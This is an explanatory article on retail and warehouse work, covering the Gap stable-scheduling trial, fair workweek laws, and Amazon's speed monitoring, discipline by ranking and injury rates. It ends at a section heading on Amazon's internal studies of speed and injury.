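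Over the same decade, some governments began to require practices that Gap had tried voluntarily. *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?* (Lambert, Henly and colleagues, 2025) counts ten municipalities and one state, Oregon, with scheduling laws.

### The seven practices

Gap scheduled its staff much as other retailers did, with a program that worked within a labor budget from head office. One manager said that when a store went over its hours, the whole district received an email with that store highlighted in red. Only 5 percent of the hourly staff worked full-time.

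The researchers interviewed managers and then developed seven practices in three San Francisco stores. Gap adopted two of them in all its US stores on October 1, 2015, before the main trial began. Managers had to publish schedules two weeks ahead and could no longer use on-call shifts. Because the control stores also had these two practices, the trial measures only what the other five added.

| Practice in treated stores | What changed | Uptake |
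|---|---|---|
| Shift swapping | Workers could trade shifts through an app without involving a manager, and managers could post extra shifts | 62 percent of part-timers in stores with the app used it to post or pick up a shift |
| Standard shift times | Managers used fewer different start and end times | Start and end times became somewhat more regular |
| Core schedules | Managers tried to give each worker the same days and times every week | Times became steadier, but days hardly changed |
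| Part-time Plus | Some part-timers got a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week | 77 workers; two stores did not take part |
| Extra staff | Gap paid for more hours at times when a store had too few people | 13 of the 19 treated stores |

Twenty-eight stores took part, 15 in the San Francisco Bay Area and 13 around Chicago. Their managers agreed to join before knowing which group their stores would be in, and only two other managers declined. The researchers matched stores by size and sales and assigned 25 of them at random. The other three, which had helped develop the practices, stayed in the treatment group, so there were 19 treatment stores and 9 controls. Most of the treatment stores in the Bay Area started in late 2015, and those in Chicago followed from February 2016.

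Gap enforced its two company-wide rules differently. It changed the scheduling program so that managers could not enter on-call shifts, which ended those shifts at once. It relied on managers to publish schedules two weeks ahead. In 25 stores they published 90 percent of schedules on time, but three stores with constant manager turnover rarely complied.

The five extra practices also depended on managers, who had promised to follow them as far as business allowed. The scheduling software still produced schedules as usual, so managers who wanted steadier ones had to change them by hand. Managers using the new practices overrode part or all of the software's schedule more than half the time.

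### How much steadier the hours became

The practices made schedules more stable, but only slightly. In weeks when a store was using them, 41 percent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 46 percent in other weeks. The chance that any two of a worker's scheduled shifts began in the same hour was 34 percent, up from 29 percent. By the last quarter of the trial, the standard deviation of a worker's weekly scheduled hours was just under six hours in the treated stores and nearly seven in the control stores. Six hours is still a large variation for someone who works about 17 hours a week.

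Workers did not get more hours overall. The Part-time Plus group went from an average of 21 hours a week to 26, but in the second quarter of 2016, staff in treated stores worked about an hour and a half less per week than staff in control stores. About half of the part-timers in both treated and control stores wanted more work. People who used the app in a given week worked an hour less than originally scheduled. Coworkers picked up 72 percent of the shifts posted on it at least a week ahead, but only 30 percent of those posted less than a day ahead.

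Changes in the number of visitors explained only 30 percent of the week-to-week variation in stores' payroll hours. Managers attributed much of the rest to head office, which Lambert had already identified as the source of the problem at other retailers. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another spent 70 hours of staff time preparing for an executive's visit that never took place. Some of the remaining variation also came from workers who called in sick or could not come. But the trial came from the human resources department and could not change shipments, promotions or executive visits, so a large source of instability remained.

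### Sales and productivity

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan et al., 2022) reports that productivity, measured as sales per hour of labor, rose 5.1 percent in the treated stores, because sales rose 3.3 percent and labor fell 1.8 percent.

The 2018 report gave a higher figure, a 7 percent rise in median sales. It estimated the effect at the middle of the sales distribution by comparing the change in treated and control stores, after adjusting for customer traffic and other differences. The 2022 article estimates the average effect of assigning a store to the treatment group. The two estimates can differ considerably when stores vary this much in size, from about 10 staff to more than 150. If mid-sized stores gained more than very large or very small ones, for example, the median would rise by more than the average. The productivity estimates are nearly the same, at 5 percent and 5.1 percent,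 so the lower sales figure does not indicate that the benefit disappeared on closer analysis. Neither sales figure measures profit, although Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* (2019) described the 7 percent as a rise in profitability.

The trial had an encouragement design, in which the researchers could assign a store to the treatment group, train its manager and supply the app, but could not make the manager follow the practices. The 5.1 percent is therefore the effect of being asked and helped to try them, including in stores that barely did. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* (2022) reports that the estimate rises to 16.4 percent in models that account for how far stores complied. The simplest such adjustment divides the effect of assignment by the difference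 in uptake between the groups. By that method, going from 5.1 to 16.4 would mean that the treated stores had adopted a little under a third of the package.

Unlike the 5.1 percent estimate, the larger, adjusted figure assumes that assignment affected sales only through the practices. But a manager who attends a training session and a launch meeting may also run the store more attentively for a while. The adjusted figure also assumes, in effect, that going from a third of the package to all of it would keep raising sales at the same rate. For a company deciding whether to ask its managers for steadier schedules, 5.1 percent is the more relevant estimate.

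Sales rose partly because the stores turned more visitors into buyers and sold them more expensive products. Managers thought regular shifts helped because people learned the tasks that went with them. Someone who works every Tuesday knows which promotion runs that day and which signs to put up. The 2018 report also found that the stores kept more of their experienced staff, though overall turnover did not change.

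Equitable Growth attributes the labor savings to workers arriving on time more often. A worker whose shift always starts at the same hour can catch the same bus. When someone is late, a coworker may have to stay on or miss a break, and the store pays for the extra time. Managers also saved time. One said that scheduling a medium-sized store used to take three or four hours and now took an hour and a half. Head office did not usually track that time, so budgets did not show the extra work that unstable scheduling created.

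Using less labor saves the store money but can mean less pay for the staff. According to Equitable Growth, the saving did not come from cutting scheduled hours. In the raw figures from the 2018 report, though, managers scheduled people for about an hour less per week when the practices were in use. That comparison mixes stores and seasons, so the practices may not have caused the difference. Still, half of the part-timers wanted more hours, and the trial is better evidence that stable schedules can pay for themselves than that they raise workers' incomes.

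### How far the result can be trusted

The trial included only 28 stores, nine of them controls, so one badly run store or a nearby street closure could noticeably shift the result. Three of the treated stores were not randomly assigned. Five stores, three treated and two control, came under San Francisco's new scheduling law just as the trial began. The managers volunteered to take part, and Gap helped fund the trial.

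The practices were introduced together, so nobody can tell which of them worked. The extra staff are an obvious candidate, because store managers could use them to serve customers who would otherwise have left. Several managers thought theft had also fallen because more people were on the floor. But the added hours cost only about $31,200 in total, or $2,400 for each of the 13 stores, while the gain in revenue was $2.9 million, according to the 2018 report. Even if half of that gain was due to chance, it would be large compared with the cost. The stores may have had so little slack that a few well-placed hours brought in far more than they cost in wages.

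The trial contradicts the belief that a retailer's schedules are already as stable as it can afford, but it cannot show how much more stable they could become. A store with completely fixed hours would presumably lose sales at busy times, and Williams and colleagues say they did not find the best level of stability.

### Sleep

Before the trial, Gap's workers slept an average of 6.2 hours on workdays and 7.9 on days off, according to the *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019). Nearly half said their schedule interfered with getting enough sleep. The new practices raised workers' ratings of their own sleep quality by 6 to 8 percent, or about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. The improvement held in several statistical models, including some that adjusted for who answered the survey.

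The other six outcomes, including stress, physical symptoms, money problems and conflict between work and family, showed mixed results or no effect. When researchers test seven unrelated outcomes, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the sleep result, because steady shift times have an obvious connection with sleep. One logistics worker described having to reverse sleeping hours every two days. But the workers rated themselves and knew about the experiment, and only 48 percent of them responded. Williams and colleagues also report a 15 percent fall in stress among parents, but they found it by looking at subgroups, so another trial is needed to confirm it.

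The changes in schedules were modest, so one would expect small effects on health. Equitable Growth argues that workers who still have on-call shifts and short notice could benefit more. That is plausible, but the trial had no such workers.

### What Gap kept

When the study ended, Gap shortened the notice period from two weeks to ten days. It had also begun to give more weight to staying within payroll hours when evaluating managers, which made them more careful about going over. In other ways it continued in the direction of the trial, moving toward offering extra hours to existing staff before hiring. Glossy's *How Gap is improving employee productivity to boost brick-and-mortar sales* describes Gap's plans to use sales data to staff busy periods better and to introduce a shift app across its stores. The app's maker, Shyft, later announced that 2,450 of the company's stores were using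 it.

An app is easy to keep because it takes managers little effort and does not constrain head office. Two weeks' notice is more restrictive because every late promotion disturbs a published schedule. Gap cut the notice period except in the stores covered by San Francisco's law, which did not allow it to drop the two-week rule.

### What the laws require

Supporters call these rules fair workweek laws. The San Francisco version requires two weeks' notice of schedules, extra pay for late changes and an honest estimate of a new worker's schedule. Employers must also offer additional hours to their part-timers before hiring anyone else. Many later laws add a minimum rest between a closing shift and the next opening one, with extra pay if the worker agrees to a shorter gap. Fair workweek laws mostly cover large chains in retail and food service, though Equitable Growth's *How Are Workers Experiencing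 Fair Workweek Laws?* (2025) notes that the industries and employer sizes covered vary from place to place.

Officials also used existing law to discourage on-call shifts. In 2015 New York's attorney general argued that these shifts broke the state's rules on pay for workers who report for duty, and six national retail brands stopped using them. The next year he and eight other attorneys general wrote to 15 retailers, all of which ended the practice or promised to.

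Advance notice makes a scheduling program commit to a plan earlier, using a less accurate forecast. The notice protects workers' evenings, but it adds spare staff only if the employer already has a reason to want them. In the staffing example with an average need of 20 workers, suppose the longer notice raises the standard deviation of demand from 4 to 5. An employer that accounts for the strain of being short-staffed should then plan for 24.2 workers instead of 23.4. One that ignores the strain still plans for exactly 20, because its best plan is the middle of the distribution, however wide the distribution is.

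The rule on offering hours restricts hiring by making a store fill open hours from its existing staff first, so the store will tend to have fewer people with longer weeks. Without the rule, an employer gains from having many part-timers on short hours, since someone is usually free to cover an open shift. This had a hidden drawback at Gap, where half of the part-timers who answered the survey had a second job and so often could not stay late when a manager needed them.

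### A price and a ban

Requiring extra pay for late schedule changes makes part of their harm to workers an expense that the scheduling program tries to minimize, but the program still makes any change that saves more than the extra pay. A ban is a constraint, so the program can't make a banned change however much it would save.

Take the store with a 30 percent chance of needing a sixth person from 5 to 8 p.m., a shift that costs $45 in wages. Suppose a law requires half pay, $22.50, when a worker is on call but not needed. Suppose too that the store loses $80 in sales when it is one person short on a busy evening, or $24 on average over all evenings. The expected costs are then as follows.

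| | No rule | Half pay for unused on-call shifts | Ban on on-call shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a sixth person on call | $13.50 | $29.25 | Not allowed |
| Schedule a sixth person | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Manage with five | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| Cheapest choice | On call | Five people | Five people |

Both rules end the on-call shift, but neither gives the sixth person a regular shift. On three evenings in ten, the other five have to handle the rush. The law protects one worker's free time, but coworkers and customers now bear some of the variation in demand. That worker also loses the shifts they would sometimes have picked up, which matters if they wanted the money.

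The premium and the ban lead to different choices when being short-staffed costs more. If each shortage costs $120, managing with five people costs $36 on average. A store facing the premium then pays $29.25 to keep someone on call, while a store facing the ban still manages with five. Under the ban, scheduling a sixth person is the cheapest choice only when a shortage costs more than $150. Under the premium, it is never the cheapest unless the payment for an unused shift reaches the full wage. This holds whatever the chance of needing the sixth person, because an on-call shift that pays less than the full wage when unused always costs less on average than a scheduled one.

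A price on late changes therefore works better than a ban when some of those changes are worth making and the payment reflects the burden on the worker. The employer can still call someone in for a real emergency, and the worker is paid extra. If the premium is too low, the employer pays it and workers' evenings remain unpredictable. A ban suits harms that money does not repair well, such as exhaustion, but it also blocks changes that workers would gladly accept for enough pay.

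New York City uses both premiums and bans. Fast-food employers pay between $10 and $75 for a late schedule change, depending on how much notice they give and whether the worker loses hours. They pay $100 when a worker's closing shift is followed too soon by an opening one. Employers rarely save $100 by having the same person close and then open, so that premium works almost like a ban. The city forbids on-call shifts in shops.

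A premium for late schedule changes affects decisions only if the person or program making those decisions has to account for it. If head office moves a promotion and the resulting premiums come out of the store's budget, the marketing department has no reason to plan better. But if head office pays the premiums from a separate account, the store manager has no reason to avoid late changes.

### What the laws changed

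Workers report that employers have largely followed the notice rules. The largest evaluation, *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (2026), covers laws in several large cities and one state. It compares changes in covered workers' schedules after each law with changes in other workers' schedules over the same period, then combines the comparisons. The laws gave workers more notice and more rest between shifts, and reduced last-minute changes. According to *Study Finds Fair Workweek Laws Improve Schedule Predictability* (Maurer, 2026), the data come from more than 87,000 hourly workers at 217 large retail and food service employers between 2017 and 2023.

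This method controls for lasting differences between cities, but its estimates could still be wrong if something else changed in the covered cities when the laws took effect, and the pandemic fell in the middle of this period. The combined estimate is also an average across the laws, so it could show an effect even if one of them was poorly enforced and did little.

Harknett and colleagues found that Seattle's scheduling law, which took effect in 2017, gave retail and food workers more financial security and better sleep, as Fortune (2021) reported. The National Women's Law Center's *Schedules Can Work* (2026), an advocacy report, cites research in which covered workers in Seattle were more likely to get their schedules ahead of time. These results complement the Gap trial, which could not measure the value of advance notice itself.

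Employers' main objection is that such laws will reduce workers' hours or eliminate jobs. A premium makes flexible labor more expensive, so employers might schedule fewer people or cut pay and benefits. *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* looked for such cuts and found no evidence of them. The Shift Project's *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (2026), a review of the research, reports no conclusive evidence that the laws reduced working hours or total employment in the industries they cover. However, a small loss of hours is hard to detect and could have been missed. The Shift Project is also not a neutral reviewer, because Harknett, one of its leaders, worked on the Seattle study.

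Pickens and Sojourner (2025) reached a similar conclusion about fast-food jobs in New York City. They modeled the law's two parts separately, the premium for late schedule changes and the duty to offer hours to existing staff. They then compared the city's employment to a weighted average of employment in other places, with the weights chosen to track the city's employment before the law. They found no effect on employment. An employment count treats someone working 12 hours a week the same as someone working 30, so this result doesn't show whether hours per worker changed. But it makes large job losses unlikely in an industry with low margins and a fairly strict law.

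Compliance is weakest where a rule depends on whether the worker agreed. These laws commonly waive the premium for changes that workers request, and many let workers refuse a late change. In Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement*, many managers described persuading workers to accept scheduling requests, yet considered the agreement completely voluntary. A worker who depends on the same manager for next week's hours may not see it as voluntary. If the manager records the change as the worker's choice, the premium is left out of the worker's pay.

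Many workers also do not know what they are owed. Those who had seen a poster about the law at work knew their rights best, though workers who are interested in their rights may also be more likely to notice posters. Training has to be repeated often because turnover is high among staff and managers. Gap removed on-call shifts from its scheduling program, a change that did not need repeating. A program could also block late schedules or add each premium to the next paycheck, but it would still miss a change that a manager arranges by phone and records as something the worker volunteered to do.

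## How warehouse software sets the pace of work

A stable schedule doesn't limit how fast people have to work. In large warehouses, software times each task, often to the second, and managers use the times to decide whom to correct and whom to dismiss. The slack here is the few seconds between items, when a worker can stretch or get a better grip on a box.

Amazon is the largest and best-documented case. It employed 39 percent of US warehouse workers in 2024, according to *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of injury records by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions. Much of what outsiders know about the company's methods comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Bernie Sanders, a persistent critic of Amazon, chaired the committee at the time. His staff interviewed 135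 current and former workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, along with 285 documents from the company.

Amazon objects that the 135 people interviewed are a tiny part of a workforce of more than 800,000. A bigger problem is that people who answer a senator's request for accounts of their work probably have more complaints than their colleagues. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how common injuries are, but they are more reliable on how the system operates, because photographs, internal documents and staff visits to two warehouses support much of what the workers described.

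### One item's route through the warehouse

When a phone charger arrives at a robotic warehouse, a worker called a stower takes it out of a bin, scans it and puts it on a tall set of shelves. A low, wheeled robot carries the shelves away. When a customer orders the charger, a robot brings the shelves to a picker, who takes out the charger and puts it in another bin. A conveyor belt carries the bin to a packer. Small orders go to a machine called SmartPac, where a worker loads the package and presses a button to seal it with heat.

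Each scan records where the charger is. Because workers also scan their badges at the start of a shift, the company can see who handled the charger and how long after the previous item. One worker gave the Senate HELP Committee a spreadsheet of a single day's data from one warehouse, in a format that managers at more than 60 sites appear to use. It lists every worker's items per hour and share of time on task, as well as the minutes that packages spent idle, so time that workers and packages spend waiting appears as the same kind of loss.

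*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how Amazon's system keeps an incomplete record of the labor people put in, so someone has to sort out the differences by hand.

### Rate, takt time and idle time

Amazon sets an expected rate for each job, measured in items handled per hour, and compares it with the worker's actual rate. Expected rates vary by building and season. The table below shows the highest ones that workers reported to the Senate HELP Committee. The last column assumes nine hours of work in a ten-hour shift.

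| Job | Expected rate per hour | Time per item | Repetitions per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowing | 350 | 10 seconds | 3,150 |
| Picking | 450 | 8 seconds | 4,050 |
| Packing orders of several items | 200 | 18 seconds | 1,800 |
| Packing with SmartPac | 600 | 6 seconds | 5,400 |

Many workers had lower targets. Of the four who gave a figure for picking, one reported 450 and three reported 350. The figures for stowing started at 220. The figure of 600 for SmartPac has better support, because three workers reported it and it appears in a photograph of a whiteboard in one warehouse.

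Takt time is the number of seconds allowed per task. Manufacturers use the term for the pace they need to keep up with orders, and Amazon uses it for the time between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over a whole shift, and another had to average seven. A timer on the first worker's screen reset to zero at each scan.

According to that worker, the average includes every interruption. A target of 13 seconds per item means 277 items an hour. Someone who spends five minutes in the restroom has to handle those items in 55 minutes, at just under 12 seconds each, or fall behind. The worker has to make up for the pause by hurrying afterward, so it isn't really slack.

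A packer near St. Louis had a card that divided her job into steps and gave the seconds allowed for each. She had 37 seconds to tape a box, fetch the order, scan and pack every item, and seal and label the box. The limit was the same whether the order contained one item or thirty. She was expected to pack 80 boxes an hour, which takes 49 minutes at 37 seconds each. That left 11 minutes for large orders, faulty equipment and anything else that went wrong.

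Idle time is time when the system records no task. Amazon told the committee that it counts "unknown idle time" when a worker spends at least 30 minutes of a shift logged off the workstation without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. Once this exceeds an hour, the company calls it time off task. In 2020 Amazon counted any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans. The company changed its monitoring policy in June 2021, after critics said its push for speed had led to injuries, according to The Star's *Amazon shifts policy on controversial worker monitoring system*.

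The system can detect that nobody scanned anything, but a manager has to find out why and decide which minutes to excuse. In December 2023, an employee at a warehouse in Washington State had 48 idle minutes between 7:30 a.m. and 12:10 p.m. and attributed them to several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. A worker at another site told the committee that broken conveyors and conversations with managers also added to her idle time. She keeps a notebook in case someone asks her to account for it.

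None of the three measures covers how carefully a person lifts. Amazon also counts mistakes such as wrong scans and disciplines people for them, much as the manufacturers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper check the quality of piecework. But the data records only that a worker who bends at the knees for every low shelf is slower.

### Discipline by rank

Amazon has repeatedly said that it has no fixed quotas, and it prefers the term "performance expectations." The wording matters because several states now regulate warehouse quotas. In at least several warehouses, low-level managers must seek out the slowest people on every shift. Their software prompts them to ask a worker for the expected rate, the takt time and the worker's own speed. One checklist includes whether the worker reads the screen in less than a second.

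Many workstations also have games in which a worker advances by completing tasks faster. Amazon denies that the games are meant to speed people up and points out that playing is voluntary. But audit software that a manager showed to the committee's staff described workers who used the games as 20 percent more productive over time. That figure is weak evidence that the games raise productivity, since fast workers may like them more, but it suggests why the company wants managers to check that the games are switched on.

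Each week, Amazon ranks workers by speed against others doing the same job in the same building, and it may formally discipline the slowest 5 percent. Repeated discipline ends in dismissal, though the company told the Senate HELP Committee that few people lose their jobs this way. The system applies to entry-level workers in fulfillment centers, the warehouses that handle online orders, once they have worked 160 hours.

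Unlike a fixed target, which everyone can meet, a ranking always puts someone last. Suppose the slowest 5 percent of pickers are at risk of discipline, and 20 pickers handle 300, 305, 310 and so on up to 395 items an hour. The one at risk is the picker at 300. If all 20 work harder and speed up by a tenth, that picker handles 330 items an hour, more than five colleagues did before, but is still last and still at risk.

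The lowest-ranked worker may not be slow. If all 20 workers are equally capable and their results differ only through luck, such as a run of awkward items, each has a one-in-twenty chance of finishing last in a given week. Over 50 weeks, a worker has a 92 percent chance of finishing last at least once and a 72 percent chance of doing so at least twice.

Ranking makes a whole group work faster only if people fear the penalty for ranking low and their rates are close enough that a little extra effort can change their rank. If one picker handles 200 items an hour and the rest handle more than 300, the rest are safe from the penalty and have no reason to hurry. When the rates are close, everyone would be better off slowing down together, since each would keep the same rank with less strain. But anyone could then reduce their risk of the penalty by speeding up slightly, so an agreement to slow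 down would be hard to keep among hundreds of workers.

Expected rates can rise in a similar way. Amazon says it bases them on what the team at each site is achieving in a given week, adjusted for the season, so it asks only for what "the vast majority" have shown they can do. Suppose a warehouse sets its target at the rate that 90 percent of its 20 pickers reached last week, which is 310. The two who missed it, at 300 and 305, speed up to 315. The next target is then 315, and a picker who worked at 310 in both weeks now falls short.

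A target like this also falls if the whole team slows down, so it need not keep rising. But it has the same weakness as retailers' labor standards based on past hours and sales. It measures the pace people reached under that week's pressure, which may be faster than they can keep up for years without injury.

In 2020, according to an internal document, workers faced discipline only if they were among the slowest 5 percent and also worked at half the expected rate or less. The second condition would remove most of this pressure. With an expected rate of 310, a picker in the example would have to fall to 155, so nobody would qualify for discipline. The committee does not know whether the condition still applies. Even so, the same document shows that speed was by far the most common reason for written discipline from the start of 2019 until March 2020, when Amazon paused the practice because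 of the pandemic. A worker whose manager says only "you are in the bottom two percent" may also hurry, unaware of the second condition.

### The walking that robots removed

Before warehouses used robots, pickers spent most of their shift walking. GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon's warehouses more efficient* reports that Robert Morua, now a senior operations manager at Amazon, recalled walking 20 miles a night as a picker. At three miles an hour, that takes six hours and 40 minutes. In a robotic warehouse, the picker stands in one place and robots bring the shelves over.

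Will Evans, a reporter who investigated Amazon's injury records, estimated in Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) that pickers who walked handled about 100 items an hour and those who worked with robots handled up to 400. At one reach per item, that is about 900 reaches over nine working hours for pickers who walked and up to 3,600 for those who worked with robots.

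Walking is waste if the goal is to maximize items picked per hour. It was hard on pickers' legs, but it rested their shoulders and backs. At 100 items an hour, a picker had 36 seconds for each item and spent most of that time not lifting anything. Robots removed the walking, and with it both the strain on the legs and the rest for the upper body. Amazon could have kept some of that rest by, for instance, asking for 200 items an hour with a pause after each, which would have doubled output instead of quadrupling it.

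Amazon's ergonomics procedure, which the Senate HELP Committee obtained, rates musculoskeletal disorders as "very likely" when a movement is frequent and takes up much of the shift. Rotating workers between jobs during the day is one remedy, because it rests one part of the body while another works. Some warehouses do this, but several workers said managers applied it unevenly or moved people only among the most strenuous jobs. One of them later reported managers had begun to enforce rotation strictly.

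Software can also take physical strain into account. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to stow and pick items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which lowered the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. If the force on the back rises in proportion to the number of items handled, handling about 5 percent more items would cancel the reduction for the back.

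### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied how robots affected injuries at Amazon, using data from more than 140 of its US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* defines severe injuries as those that cause people to miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries include sprains and strains from repetition, which often put a worker on lighter duties.

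The percentages apply to different starting numbers, so they aren't enough to show whether total injuries rose. The total would have fallen only if, without robots, severe injuries had been more than 1.9 times as common as non-severe ones. Across all of Amazon's US warehouses and delivery sites in 2020, injuries that kept people off work were less common than other injuries, so it seems more likely that the total rose.

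The study uses a triple-difference method. It compares the change in one group with the change in another, as the evaluation of fair workweek laws does, and then adds a further comparison. Busy seasons offer a useful comparison because, if pace causes minor injuries, the gap between robotic and traditional warehouses should widen when orders surge. The rise in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to the faster pace. They also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, some of whom reported that expected pick rates were two to three times higher in robotic warehouses.

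Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random. The robotic buildings may have differed in age, products or management, and a statistical comparison adjusts for such differences correctly only if they affect injuries in the ways the model assumes. Recordkeeping is a particular concern because robotic warehouses may have had more light work to offer injured people. If so, some strains that would have meant a week at home elsewhere would count as non-severe there, even if the injuries were identical. This could account for part of both results. The data also come from one company and end in 2020.

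Simpler comparisons give conflicting results. The investigative outlet Reveal found that serious injuries were 50 percent more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019, as Engadget reported. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* gives a rate of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54 percent higher than at other sites. But Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and injuries causing lost time in 2022. Part of the conflict may come from how "serious" is defined. If Reveal counted people on light duty as seriously injured, as the union coalition does, its figure includes many of the strains that Ravindran and colleagues call non-severe.

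Injuries described as "minor" can still keep workers from their normal duties for weeks. Amazon's workers spent 1.69 million days on light duty in 2024, according to the Strategic Organizing Center. That is an average of 46 days for every injury that led to lost time or light duty.

### A retailer where robots did not raise the pace

Robots do not necessarily make work faster. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 fulfillment centers of another US retailer, which he calls Sigma. Some centers used robots, some used conveyor belts, and in others pickers pulled carts by hand. The products and procedures were otherwise the same. Neither Sigma's productivity standards nor workers' output differed significantly among the three kinds of center. Workers in robotic centers found the job about as physically demanding as those with carts did.

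The robots reduced workers' latitude. Workers in robotic centers had less say over their tasks and less variety than those in cart centers, felt less support from supervisors and coworkers, and worried more about losing their jobs. They were also less satisfied and more inclined to quit. A cart picker chooses the route and can talk to someone on the way. A worker with a robot can start and stop it but has to wait for it before the next task, and must stay in an area that others cannot enter. Workers learn to pick with robots in about an hour, compared with several weeks for the older methods, so they are probably also easier to replace.

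Some of Sigma's robots bring shelves to a fixed station, as Amazon's do, while others travel around the building with the worker. People at the fixed stations reported higher physical demands, less support and more alienation than people who worked with the travelling robots.

The survey compares different buildings at one point in time, and Sigma's executives decided which ones got robots. Kowalski found little sign that they had chosen centers where jobs were already worse. His results for robots and conveyors were similar, which suggests that the problem in both cases was being tied to a machine. The contrast with Amazon suggests that an employer can install robots without changing the expected rate.

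### What workers make of the system

Many people who work with the robots prefer that to working without them. In the posts that Ravindran and colleagues analyzed, workers described robotic warehouses as "not physically exhausting" and better than the older kind, according to George Mason University. Others wrote of burnout or of "zoning out". The same person could easily report both, since the job involves less walking and more monotony.

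Cheon and Erickson followed Amazon workers' online communities during two years of research and interviewed 16 people from the company's fulfillment centers. They focus on what workers call "tricks" for dealing with a system that constantly tracks them. They interpret some of these tricks as rejection of the system and others as resistance that also goes along with it. Sixteen interviews can show that such practices exist but not how common they are.

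Their explanation draws on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. The game relieved the boredom and gave people a sense of winning. It also led them to produce more for the company without anyone forcing them. Amazon supplies some of the games itself. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that the games could break up the monotony but had taken a serious toll on her body. Workers' enjoyment of a fast pace is therefore not good evidence that the pace is safe.

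### Injury rates at Amazon and elsewhere

US employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid, cause lost time or put the worker on restricted duties. The usual rate is

recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated the following rates for 2024 from the records that employers sent to the federal government.

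| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Amazon warehouses | Other US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| All recordable injuries | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Lost time | 1.0 | about 1.5 |
| Light duty | 4.9 | about 1.5 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The coalition counts injuries that lead to lost time or light duty as "serious" and emphasizes that Amazon's rate, 5.9, is nearly double the 3.0 elsewhere. But its figures also show that Amazon's workers were less likely than others to miss work because of an injury, so light duty accounts for the whole difference. Amazon may have more strains and fewer accidents, as the robot study would suggest, or it may give light work to injured people whom another employer would send home. Giving them light work would change how their injuries are classified but not the total rate, which is still two-thirds higher at Amazon.

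Amazon says its warehouses should be compared with others that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own have 1,400 on average. In 2023 the official average for warehouses of that size was 5.4 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 4.8 for all warehouses and about 6.5 at Amazon. The Senate HELP Committee replies that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses were that large. It also points out that Amazon employed nearly 80 percent of the people who worked in warehouses of that size, so the average largely reflected Amazon's own injury rate.

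The Nation (2024) reports that Amazon had 79 percent of the employees in large warehouses and 86 percent of the injuries. Amazon therefore had about 1.6 times as many injuries per employee as other companies' large warehouses, so warehouse size explains little of its higher injury rate. The Nation also reports that Amazon's injury rate in 2023 was more than one and a half times that of TJX, the owner of T.J. Maxx, and almost three times Walmart's.

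Amazon's sites that report as courier and delivery services had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, below the industry average of 9.7. However, Amazon's figure excludes most of the drivers who deliver its parcels because they work for contractors, whereas carriers such as UPS employ their own drivers. Amazon also moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category in its 2021 records, and the Strategic Organizing Center found no visible change in the work done there.

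In March 2026 Amazon reported that its rate of recordable injuries in US warehouses fell by 16 percent in 2025 and by 39 percent over six years, while the lost-time rate stayed level in 2025. Applied to earlier figures, these reductions imply a rate of between 5.2 and 5.5 per 100 workers, still at least 40 percent above the rate in other warehouses in 2024. The six-year comparison starts from 2019, an unusually bad year in which the rate was 24 percent higher than in 2017. Amazon also aimed to halve its overall rate from 6.6 to 3.3 between 2020 and 2025, but the latest reductions would bring it to about 5.

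Injuries also rise when orders do. Amazon recorded 1,032 lost-time and light-duty injuries in the week of Prime Day 2024, about a third more than the week before. People work more hours in such weeks, so these counts overstate the increase in risk per hour worked. Understaffing may also contribute. Internal documents show that Amazon filled only 71 percent of the positions it needed for the 2021 Prime Day season. A warehouse that is short of workers at its busiest time can let parcels wait or make its workers go faster, and Amazon's promise of fast delivery gives it a reason to avoid delays.

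Even in a fair comparison between companies, Amazon's injury rate could be higher for reasons other than speed. The company may have more inexperienced workers or record injuries more thoroughly, although the Senate committee suspects that Amazon leaves some out, which the company denies. Isolating the effect of speed requires evidence from inside the company, such as its internal studies and the testimony in a Washington State case, where a judge ruled that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous.

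## Does speed cause injury? Amazon's internal studies and the Washington case

Amazon had records of how fast people worked and who got hurt. From 2020 to 2022, several of its teams used those records to study whether speed causes injury, and they reached different conclusions.

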